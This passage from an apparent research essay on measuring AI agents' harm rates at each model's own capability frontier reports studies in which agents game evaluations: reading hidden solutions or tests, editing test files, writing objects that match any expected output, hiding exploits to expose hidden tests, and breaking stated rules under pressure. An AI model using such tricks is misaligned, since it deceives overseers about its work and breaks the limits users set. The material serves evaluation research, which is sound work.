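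*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) varied how hard it was to succeed honestly, using datasets instead of games. Seven agents had to build models that predict a number or a category from 50 measurements, and each dataset contained a shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on fresh data. Agents cheated in 70.7% of runs with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues think the rate fell because an honest pattern is easier to find in more data. The rate did not fall on the task where an agent could look up a user's other results instead of predicting them. On that task, the shortcut seems to have remained the easiest way to get a high score at every dataset size.

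### Stated stakes and real obstacles

If effort drives the choice, telling an agent that a task matters should change its behavior less than making the task harder does. Roth and colleagues tested this with prompts at three levels of stress. The mildest told the agent to win, the next promised rewards and punishments, and the strongest warned that another model would replace it if it failed. The prompts had only a marginal effect, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under greater stress. Instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating in all five models, but even an explicit ban did not eliminate it. In the rule above, such instructions raise r_m and leave both costs unchanged.

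In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) similarly distinguish between pressure from wording and pressure from the situation. They argue that an agent comes under pressure when complying takes a lot of time or resources, or becomes impossible. In one of their travel-planning tasks, the user has to reach Tokyo by 9 a.m., but a rule forbids flying. The agent searches the trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries again, and then books a flight as an exception.

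Jiang and Tang compared models under low and high pressure, scoring the share of applicable rules that an agent obeyed at each step. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's score fell from 71.1% to 54.5%, while the share of tasks in which it reached its goal rose from 60.9% to 69.0%. Breaking the rules seems to have helped it reach its goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell further, from 69.2% to 46.8%, but it also reached its goal less often, with its success rate falling from 66.3% to 58.5%. Success rose for only two of the five models in the basic setup, so trading safety for success cannot be the whole explanation.

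Some of the lapses look like mistakes. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, seldom gave reasons for breaking its rules, so Jiang and Tang think it mostly lost track of them in long tasks. Forgetting rules is a second way for difficulty to raise harm, separate from temptation. The harm curve can be the same whether a model forgets a limit on a long task or deliberately overrides it.

The experiment does not fully separate the effects of obstacles from those of wording. Its high-pressure tasks combine strict rules with urgent requests, and some have no solution that obeys the rules. Jiang and Tang report that without the urgency, an agent facing the same dead end declined the task and explained why. That suggests urgent language can matter when honest work has failed, even though it made little difference in the games. The scores are also shares of rule checks rather than runs, so they cannot be used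 as harm rates.

### Tasks at the edge of ability

None of these experiments set tasks at the limit of a particular agent's ability. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) came closer, with 20 repairs to three large software projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui estimated each task's difficulty from how much the results varied between repeated attempts. Results vary little on tasks that an agent always solves or always fails, and more on tasks at the edge of its ability, which it solves only some of the time.

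Eight models attempted each task three times. Gui counted an agent as cheating if it searched for the finished repair, for example in later versions of the project's history or elsewhere on the machine. The test environment contained no finished repairs and had no internet access, so the study measured attempts to cheat that could not succeed. The agents usually began with honest work and started searching when they got stuck.

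Across the 20 tasks, more models tended to cheat on those with more variable results. Seven of the eight models cheated on the task whose results varied most, which was to repair a faulty check in a compiler's debugging code. No model cheated on a task that only involved correcting a malformed email address.

This evidence about the agents' own frontiers is only suggestive. Each task had one difficulty estimate for all eight models, so a task at the limit of one model's ability may have been routine for another. Gui also chose the tasks to be hard enough to trigger cheating, and the results record which kinds of cheating occurred in any of three runs, not how often. The results therefore can't be used to calculate a capability-matched harm rate.

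Gui's explanation also differs from the cost comparison. It holds that the models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them, and that they keep searching even where there are none to find. The two explanations are compatible if training taught the models that such searches take little effort and often work, but they suggest different remedies for developers. If the habit comes from leaky training environments, fixing those environments should lower the harm rate at every level of task difficulty.

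### Harder tasks with less harm

Harm can also become less common as tasks get harder. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on arithmetic puzzles where a model could either find the right sum or tamper with the program that checked it. They first showed the models step-by-step solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which involved cheating. They then rewarded the models for passing the check, and several learned to cheat in most of their attempts.

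Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. Among programs that passed the visible tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B cheated in 41% on HumanEval and 10% on LeetCodeDataset; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 38% and 14%; and Qwen3-8B in 17% and 10%. The rates were lower on the harder problems, which Khalifa and colleagues suggest make the cheating itself harder to carry out.

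In the terms of the rule, the explanation is that K_m rose along with H_m. This is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. A typical cheat was to write the expected answers to the visible tests into the program, and copying three answers takes about the same work whether the problem is easy or hard. The rate could also have fallen because of how it is calculated. Some honest LeetCode programs had bugs but still passed the few visible tests, and each of them lowers the measured share of cheating. If such programs are more common on LeetCode, the rate would fall even if cheating were no harder. The experiment in which Roth and colleagues hid the solution file is better evidence that cheats requiring more work are rarer, because it changed little else.

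Impossible tasks do not always produce the most cheating. In one *BAITBENCH* task, the categories were assigned at random, so no honest method could beat 50% accuracy. Agents cheated in 16.3% of those runs, compared with more than 70% on each of the other two tasks. An agent could finish honestly by reporting that the data contained no pattern, while faking an improvement required fitting random labels. Prasad and colleagues also used a lenient standard that did not count reading the test answers as cheating if the final program did not use them. Their two automated judges disagreed most on this task, with cheating rates of 11.7% and 21.0%.

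The relation changes again when the user asks for something harmful. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 375 harmful requests, grouped by the number of tool calls they required. Refusal rates neither rose nor fell steadily as the number of tool calls increased. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, refused more of the requests that needed the most calls than of those that needed the fewest. Ma and colleagues argue that agents can look safer on complex requests because they fail to plan them, and that this failure appears as a refusal.

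When the task itself is harmful, a longer request takes more work to carry out but about the same effort to refuse, so difficulty pushes the harm rate down. However, having to plan can also make an agent less cautious. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-235B-Thinking refused 70.1% of harmful requests when it was told which tool to use at each step, but only 27.2% when it had to choose the tools itself. An agent that has to plan more may therefore refuse less and also complete less, and which effect is larger can differ between models.

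### When a harm curve rises, stays flat or falls

Under the cost rule, the harm curve for shortcuts rises if the work needed to do a task honestly grows faster than the work needed to cheat. The agent must also be able to find the shortcut, and the tasks must include some where cheating saves less work than the agent will do to avoid it and some where it saves more. Suppose an agent playing the Tower of Hanoi will make up to 50 extra moves to avoid using the bug. With five disks, cheating saves 22 moves, so the agent plays honestly. With six disks, cheating saves 52 moves, so the agent cheats. A tester who stopped at five disks would see a flat curve with no cheating and might conclude that the agent won't cheat on harder tasks either.

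A curve can also be flat because the agent is barely reluctant or extremely reluctant to act unsafely. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of the arithmetic puzzles after training. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the same model solved about 78% of such puzzles correctly. It must therefore have cheated on many puzzles it could have solved, and harder puzzles could have raised the rate only slightly.

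At the other extreme, Gui tested Claude Opus 4.8 separately as a baseline and judged none of its 60 attempts (three on each of 20 tasks) to be cheating. This is some evidence of a flat curve near zero, but a true rate of up to about 6% could still produce no cheating in 60 attempts. The tasks may also have been well within the model's ability. Removing the shortcuts from the tasks would flatten the curve too, but it would not show how reluctant the agent is to take them.

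The harm curve falls when the unsafe action gets harder faster than honest work does, or when the agent gives up before it has a chance to act unsafely. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest cheating rate in *BAITBENCH*, at 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. It cheated in 46.8% of the runs where it did record experiments. If harder tasks cause more runs without experiments, an agent's harm curve could rise as honest work becomes difficult and then fall as the agent stops getting far enough to cheat.

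As tasks get harder, an agent may take some unsafe actions more often and others less often. For example, it might cheat more on harder programming tasks but complete fewer harmful requests as those requests get longer. A harm rate that pooled the two could stay level across every difficulty even though both were changing.

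## How to measure harm at each model's own frontier

Thaman and Roth and colleagues made tasks harder for every agent at once, so one level could be routine for a strong agent and out of reach for a weak one. To measure a capability-matched harm rate, a tester has to find each agent's own frontier first:

1. Build tasks at several levels of difficulty and put the same shortcuts in all of them.
2. Run the agent and record separately whether each run solved the task and whether it contained an unsafe action.
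3. Fit a curve that predicts honest success from difficulty.
4. Choose a success rate, such as 50%, and find the difficulty at which the curve reaches it.
5. Run the agent on fresh tasks of that difficulty and check that its honest success rate is close to the target.
6. Report the share of those fresh runs that contain an unsafe action, with its margin of error.

Existing task sets rarely offer the same shortcuts in every task. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three frontier models look for ways to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands. The models found working shortcuts in 409 tasks (22%). If most of the tasks with shortcuts were easy, an agent's measured harm rate would fall as tasks got harder, even if its propensity to cheat stayed the same.

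The curve also needs enough tasks near the frontier. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks took a person between one and four hours, the range where the leading models' 50% lengths fell in 2025.

Fresh tasks matter because luck affects the agent's results on the first set. If the tester kept the tasks on which the agent happened to succeed half the time, the agent's success rate could easily change on a second attempt. An unsafe run also can't count as an honest success, so reusing the first runs would let the same chance events affect both the difficulty match and the harm rate.

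### A calculation with invented counts

Suppose a tester gives 40 tasks at each of five lengths to a hypothetical agent, C, and runs each task once. Whenever C cheats, it passes the grader.

| Time a skilled person needs | Honest successes | Cheating runs | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 29 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 hours | 11 | 10 | 19 |
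| 4 hours | 5 | 14 | 21 |

A METR-style curve gives C a 50% length of 60 minutes, with a steepness β of about 1.4. The tester then runs C on 200 fresh one-hour tasks. C solves 98 honestly, which is close to the 50% target. It fails 72 honestly and cheats on the other 30, so its matched harm rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%.

### How cheating spoils the match

The 60-minute frontier counts every cheating run as a failure. If the tester counts those runs as successes, the task length at which C's fitted success rate is 50% rises to about 165 minutes. C solves only about a fifth of tasks that long without cheating, and based on the counts in the table, it would probably cheat on about 30% of them. The tester would report twice the correct harm rate because the tasks are much harder than intended. This error is larger for agents that cheat more, so where harm rises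 with difficulty, the error exaggerates the gap between a frequent cheater and an honest agent.

Dropping the cheating runs gives a 50% length of about 79 minutes, which is also too long. Only 26 of the 40 runs on four-hour tasks remain, and C's success rate among them is 19% instead of 12.5%. Agents often start to cheat when honest work goes badly, so too many of the remaining runs are ones that were going well. The hack-free win rate that Roth and colleagues report for their text games can have the same bias, because it counts only games in which the agent did not cheat.

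The choice can matter far more with a real model. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Its 50% length was 11.3 hours with cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with those runs dropped, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. Dropping them left no data for several informative long tasks, and the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Someone measuring this model's matched harm rate would not know whether to build tasks that take a person a day and a half of work or nearly seven weeks.

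METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which follows from the definition of honest success. But this biases the measurement when an agent cheats on tasks it could have solved. Each such run lowers the agent's honest success rate, so the tester matches a habitual cheater to tasks that are too easy for it. If an agent cheats on almost every task, there is no frontier to find. For example, the small model that cheated on 96% of its arithmetic puzzles after training had an honest success rate of at most 4% on them.

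C's counts put limits on this bias. Without a chance to cheat, C would have solved between 20 and 26 of the 40 one-hour tasks, provided its other runs had gone the same way. Its 50% length without shortcuts would therefore be between 60 and 165 minutes. The tester could narrow that range by running copies of the tasks with the shortcuts removed, but removing them must not make honest work harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored the lost success, although some ways of cheating still worked.

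### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, searched its old test logs for cheating and published the results in November 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to attack a server through one specified software flaw. In one run, GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. At least 4.8% of the logs on that benchmark contained a success due to cheating, compared with 0.3% on a set of security puzzles called Cybench.

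CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that testers can discard cheating runs when they are rare and should consider marking them as failures when they are common. For a matched rate, marking them as failures is safer even when cheating looks rare overall, because it may be concentrated near the frontier. C cheated in 17% of its runs, but in only 2.5% of those on the shortest tasks and 35% of those on the longest. Cheating can even account for every pass on a task. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found this on five of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under the ordinary instructions, so the pass rate would count those tasks as solved when no model had solved them honestly.

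The harm count also needs a different test from the success count. NIST's *Background* explains that a solution is invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. That rule is right for counting honest successes, but an action is unsafe only if it breaks a stated or obvious limit, and it can be unsafe even if it achieves nothing. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successful cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, agents edited test files that the grader restored before scoring. Such an edit should count towards the harm rate, but it does not invalidate an otherwise correct solution as a measure of ability.

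CAISI found these cases by having several language models read each log alongside the intended solution, and people checked the successful cheats. The reviewers could still have missed some cases.

### Shortcuts planted in terminal tasks

A tester can avoid part of the detection problem by planting the shortcuts. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added an "admin" folder to each of 89 terminal tasks. The folder contains the task's reference solution and its tests, and monitoring software logs any access to them. A script adds the folder automatically, so the same two shortcuts can go into tasks at every level of difficulty. The software cannot detect other ways of cheating, so the resulting rates are a lower bound.

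Roth and colleagues ran five models under five sets of instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent used a planted shortcut.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Warning about a leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
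| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so a rate near 30% is uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

Roth and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three classes by the average time models took to solve them legitimately, with tasks that no model solved in the hardest class. Under the general warning, agents tended to cheat more on harder tasks. The classes are the same for every model, so these results are still not matched rates.

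A tester could make a rough version of this measurement from the released runs. They could estimate each model's honest success rate from the runs where the instructions banned using the folder, since four of the five models rarely or never cheated in those, and its harm rate from the runs where the instructions gave a general warning. The estimate would be imprecise because each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions and the hardest class has only 22 tasks.

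### Impossible tasks

If a task has no honest solution, every agent's honest success rate on it is zero. Agents tested on any set of such tasks are therefore already matched at zero success, so the tester needs no curve and the matched rate equals the fixed-suite rate.

Zhong and colleagues built *ImpossibleBench* from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. A one-off change replaces one expected answer with a wrong one, such as requiring a function to return 5 when it should return 4. A conflicting change keeps the correct test and adds another that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that the official repair or the unrepaired program could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on the tests they had failed.

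In October 2025, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 on 49%. But GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where its honest success rate was also zero. Those tasks used a simpler scaffold without tools, among other differences. Matching agents on honest success therefore doesn't control for everything that affects cheating.

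Newer models cheat even more on impossible tasks. In August 2026, Roth and colleagues reported rates of 78% to 100% on *ImpossibleBench* for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, reports a 95% rate for Kimi K3 over 60 runs. Rates this close to the maximum make it hard to tell models apart.

Some of the impossible tasks are also defective. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the benchmark's own changes broke the test files. Some of those files no longer compile. A broken file could lower the measured rate by blocking some ways of cheating, or raise it if an agent repairs the file in good faith and the repair is counted as cheating.

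### Propensity or skill at fabrication

Zhong and colleagues present the cheating rate on impossible tasks as a measure of propensity. Thaman disagrees, writing that *ImpossibleBench* measures "*capability* for fabrication" and that the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures propensity, because its tasks can be solved honestly.

The scoring supports Thaman's reading because it excludes failed attempts to cheat. Some methods of cheating also take skill. OpenAI's models sometimes wrote objects that compare as equal to whatever the test expects, or code that counts how often the test has called it and changes its answer accordingly.

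The best evidence for Zhong and colleagues' position is that a model's cheating rate can change greatly while its ability stays the same. The rewording that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks did not significantly change scores on the original problems. In another experiment, where agents could end a run by reporting that the task was faulty, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though both models were still just as able to fabricate a pass. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

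These results show that a model's willingness to cheat strongly affects its rate, but a difference between two models may instead arise because one is better at making its cheating work. Skill matters less when models cheat by editing the test file, which any competent coding agent can do and which accounted for more than 79% of the Claude models' cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Counting attempts to cheat as well as passes would largely separate willingness from skill.

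The disagreement is also partly about which situation should count. *ImpossibleBench* tests agents on tasks they can't solve honestly, while Thaman's models solved most of their tasks. A model could behave very differently in the two situations. The four models that cheated on at least 78% of the impossible tasks cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in *EvilGenie*, most of which have honest solutions. The models' ranking can also change. Of those four, GLM-5.2 cheated least on *ImpossibleBench* and most on the terminal tasks with planted shortcuts.

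### Whether agents misread the rules

An agent might use a shortcut because it thinks the user allows it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a note in the planted folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. It is hard to call it a clear breach when Claude Opus 5, given no warning, read the tests on one task, then told the user and offered to redo the work without them.

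The rates under the explicit bans are easier to interpret. Four of the five models used the shortcuts in 23% to 45% of runs without a warning, but in less than 5% of runs with either ban. For those models, the unwarned rate overstates how readily they break a clear rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro still entered the folder in 16% of the runs where it was banned from reading the contents. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could execute the files as long as it did not read them.

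A warning can make an agent more reluctant to do what it already knew was wrong, so a drop in the harm rate after a warning doesn't prove that the agent had misread the task. After a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, which didn't name any files, the four more compliant models still used the reference solution or the tests in 12% to 25% of runs.

Misread instructions also explain less of the cheating on complex tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. The strict prompt told agents to stop and report a faulty test, so ambiguity can hardly explain most of the 54%. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad and colleagues found that prompts emphasizing valid results cut reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, and that agents often submitted results they had recognized as invalid.

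*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 endorsed a shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 86% of 120 runs on impossible coding tasks. The dilemmas were about different tasks, so GPT-5.6 could still have misunderstood the coding instructions. However, the study also checked three models' cheating runs for disclosure, and the models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of them. An agent that believed it had found a legitimate way around a faulty test would have had little reason to leave that out.

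A matched rate requires equally clear rules at every level of difficulty. CAISI found that its CVE-Bench instructions banned looking up any additional information about a flaw, although its staff considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. If harder tasks have vaguer rules, a rising harm rate could reflect confusion about the rules. Agents also need an acceptable way to stop at every level, as the experiment with GPT-5 and o3 showed.

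### Difficulty on more than one scale

Matching treats difficulty as a single scale, but completing a task and completing it safely can be hard for different reasons. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write plans for robots. In one example, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but is dangerous, while putting it in a closed drawer is safe. The models had to infer the danger from the description.

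Zhang and colleagues compared the tasks that most models failed with those that most models managed, measuring the differences in standard deviations. Tasks that were hard to complete had much longer plans (a difference of 0.99), but plan length had little to do with how hard it was to avoid danger (0.21). A tester who graded these tasks by length would therefore mostly be grading how hard they were to complete. The number of extra steps needed for safety was clearly related to how hard it was to avoid danger (0.63), but almost unrelated to how hard a task was to complete (−0.12).

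The share of tasks that a model completed safely was close to the rate at which its plans worked multiplied by the rate at which it avoided danger. The same honest success rate can therefore come from different weaknesses. Suppose one agent completes every task but does half of them dangerously, while another completes half its tasks, all safely, and does no harm on the rest. Both have 50% honest success, but their harm rates are 50% and 0%. The matched rate correctly separates them, but the first agent is nowhere near the limit of what it can complete. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with extended reasoning resembled the first agent. It produced a working plan for 99.3% of the harder tasks, but only 56.7% of those plans were safe. A matched rate should therefore be reported with the agent's total completion rate, so that readers can tell how far incomplete tasks or unsafe completions account for its frontier.

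### Temptation, stakes and self-knowledge

Shortcuts save more work on harder tasks, so planting the same ones at every difficulty doesn't make them equally tempting. Some of that extra temptation should count in the harm curve, because hard tasks in real use have it too. But changing the kind of shortcut with difficulty would distort the comparison, because models differ in which kinds they take. In the text games, Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56% and exploited bugs in 32%. If easy tasks had hidden solutions and hard ones had bugs, GPT-5.4 would seem to become less safe as difficulty increased, and Grok 4.1 Fast would seem to become safer.

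The possible damage from an unsafe run may also grow with task difficulty. A strong agent's frontier tasks could involve whole software systems, while a weak agent's involve a single file, but the harm rate counts all unsafe runs equally. Testers can give agents the same permissions at every difficulty level, but this makes the hardest tasks somewhat less realistic.

The effect of difficulty may also depend on whether the agent predicts that it will fail. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of success on terminal tasks before starting. All three were overconfident, the weaker ones more so. On the harder of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 15 points and the small model Qwen3.5-9B by 41. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success and then failed all 32 attempts.

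A weak agent that expects to succeed has less reason to look for a shortcut, even at its own frontier. It may also not notice when it has failed. Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts at another task successful when only one was. Its matched harm rate could therefore be lower than a stronger agent's because it judges its own work less accurately, even if both are equally reluctant to cheat. Testers could check for this by recording each agent's predicted success alongside its actual success.

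However, agents probably don't cheat only because they expect to fail. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, half of the first uses of a shortcut came in the first quarter of a run, often before the agent could have learned much from failing. Some agents may simply open whatever they find while exploring, and their distance from their frontier would matter less.

### Choosing 50% or 20% success

C's 50% length is one hour, and its 20% length is about two hours and 40 minutes by METR's formula. C cheats on 15% of the one-hour tasks and, judging from the counts in the table, on about 29% at the longer length. Suppose another invented agent, D, cheats in 20% of runs at its own 50% length and in 22% at its own 20% length, because it tends to give up on very hard tasks. C is safer than D when the tester matches them at 50% honest success, but less safe at 20%.

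This could not happen with models A and B, because their formulas made the same fraction of runs without honest success unsafe at every difficulty. For C that fraction rises from 30% to about 37% as tasks get harder, and for D it falls from 40% to about 28%. Either pattern is plausible for a real agent.

The success target also limits the harm rate, since an unsafe run never counts as an honest success. The harm rate can reach at most 50% at a 50% target and 80% at a 20% target. Lower targets leave more room for differences between agents to appear, but they need much longer tasks. GPT-5's 50% length, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80% length was only 25 minutes, as the forum writer tdko noted in 2025. On the same curve, its 20% length would be about twelve and a half hours.

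A tester should therefore choose the target before seeing any harm counts, because the choice could determine which model looks safer. With a larger budget, the tester could measure harm at honest success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, and use impossible tasks to measure it at 0%.

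## Other ways to separate unwillingness from inability

Running fresh tasks at each agent's own difficulty limit is expensive, and a tester may have only the results of one fixed suite. Two main methods separate unwillingness from inability in such results. One counts only the runs in which the agent did something relevant. The other fits a statistical model with separate terms for what an agent can do and what it tends to do.

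### Counting only relevant actions

Suppose a user asks a phone agent to download a song, and the app shows a page selling a subscription. Paying without permission is unsafe, and stopping to ask the user is safe. An agent that taps a blank part of the screen also spends no money, but only because it does nothing useful.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, collected 700 such moments from recordings of people using more than 130 Chinese phone apps. They showed eight models the user's instruction, the recent steps and the current screen, and asked for the next action. They then sorted each action as safe, unsafe or neither. Refusing a harmful request, asking for confirmation and canceling a payment all count as safe where the situation calls for them. The conditional safe-action rate leaves out the third group:

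conditional safe-action rate = safe actions / (safe actions + unsafe actions)

The last column of the table is 100% minus this rate, which makes it a conditional harm rate. The figures cover the 684 moments that software could score, and the table lists the models from best to worst at ordinary phone tasks.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Unsafe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
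| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 14.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 19.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 12.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 39.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 62.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 79.8% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 33.3% |

AutoGLM took slightly fewer unsafe actions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it rarely did anything relevant. When it did, it was more than twice as likely as Gemini to choose the unsafe action.

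Across the eight models, performance on ordinary phone tasks correlated at 0.91 with the rate of producing any relevant action, but at only 0.24 with the conditional safe-action rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that general ability does not reliably predict safe choices. Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81, but the evidence linking ability to relevant action is much stronger.

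Tang and colleagues also reduced five models' ability by removing the screenshot, and compared their actions in 200 of the moments with and without it. Without the screenshot, the raw harm rate, or share of unsafe actions, fell on average from 13.0% to 4.1%, which made the models look three times safer. The unsafe share of relevant actions, calculated from the averages, fell only from 20% to 18%. A measure of propensity should change little when ability falls, and this one did so on average, but Kimi K2.5's share rose from 44% to 59% while the other four models' shares fell.

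The conditional rate has the same weakness as the hospital comparison, because it judges each model on a different mix of cases. Of AutoGLM's 195 relevant actions, 175 came from two of the five kinds of moment, harmful requests and steps that need the user's confirmation. AutoGLM took no relevant action on any of the 77 deceptive screens, so its conditional rate gives no evidence of how it would handle a deceptive screen if it learned to read one.

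### When declining is the safe choice

The result can depend on which actions count as relevant. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models tools for reaching sensitive data in six fields, including finance, law and medicine. It asked the models for data that each field's rules put off limits, mostly using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It counted a run as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

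Under ordinary instructions, the models' safe rates ranged from 21% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among runs with at least one tool call, they ranged only from 11% to 24%. Claude made no tool call in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools rather than from following the rules better.

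But these requests were for forbidden data, and in most of the fields any call to a data tool was forbidden, so making no call was the right response. Leaving out the runs without a call removes most of the runs in which Claude behaved well and keeps all the runs in which it behaved badly. Claude attempted something forbidden in about 20 of every 100 runs and DeepSeek in about 79, a difference that would matter to a company with confidential records.

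Counting only runs with a tool call also hides most of the effect of a safety instruction. When Cartagena and Teixeira told GPT-5.2 to check that each request was authorized, the unsafe share of all its runs fell from 69% to 27%. Among runs with a tool call, the unsafe share fell only from 89% to 85%, because the instruction worked mostly by stopping the model from calling tools at all.

Avoiding tools isn't always a sign of caution, though. An instruction to call tools freely raised DeepSeek's safe rate from 21% to 50%, because the share of its runs without a tool call rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain the change, but the instruction probably didn't make the model more careful. The conditional rate, which covers only runs with a tool call, is the better guide here, since it rose only from 14% to 22%.

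Three invented agents show what is at stake. Each handles 100 requests that it ought to decline or complete in a restricted way.

| | Agent E | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined and told the user why | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Did nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Completed the request safely | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Acted unsafely | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Harm rate, all runs | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| Harm rate, only runs that went ahead | 50% | 50% | 50% |
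| Harm rate, counting declining as relevant | 15% | 50% | 50% |

Agent G's last figure is 50% because its 70 useless runs drop out, which leaves 15 unsafe runs among 30.

Careful E and incapable G look the same over all runs. If the tester keeps only the runs in which the model went ahead, all three look the same, which hides E's caution. If the tester counts declining as a relevant action, they can distinguish E from the other two and see that G is as inclined to act unsafely as F but less able.

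Tang and colleagues count declining this way. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary requests with risky consequences, likewise records safe completion, deferral and unsafe action separately. An agent gets credit for deferring only if it asks the user for a decision and has done nothing unsafe beforehand.

That last condition is necessary because a model can refuse in words while it acts. When Cartagena and Teixeira encouraged GPT-5.2 to use its tools, it refused in its final message in 266 runs but had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* points out that refusing can also be a fault because it leaves the user stranded, so a tester needs to include some permitted requests to see whether the agent declines those too.

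Some runs will remain hard to classify. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, faced this problem on a test where models' share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%. They calculated each score twice, counting every invalid output first as safe and then as unsafe. Applying the same method to the phone results gives AutoGLM a harm rate between 9.5% and 81%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro a rate between 10.4% and 38%. The ranges overlap, so whether Gemini is safer, as its better conditional rate suggests, depends on what AutoGLM would have done had it been able to act.

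### Checking ability before adding the risk

A tester can avoid selecting runs by what the agent did when tempted by starting with tasks the agent can already complete. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) did this with ordinary computer tasks. It kept the instructions unchanged and added a hazard to each task's surroundings, such as a file that a careless edit would overwrite, while keeping a safe way to finish. The agent completed all 45 modified tasks, 28 safely and 17 unsafely, so inability could not be mistaken for caution in any run.

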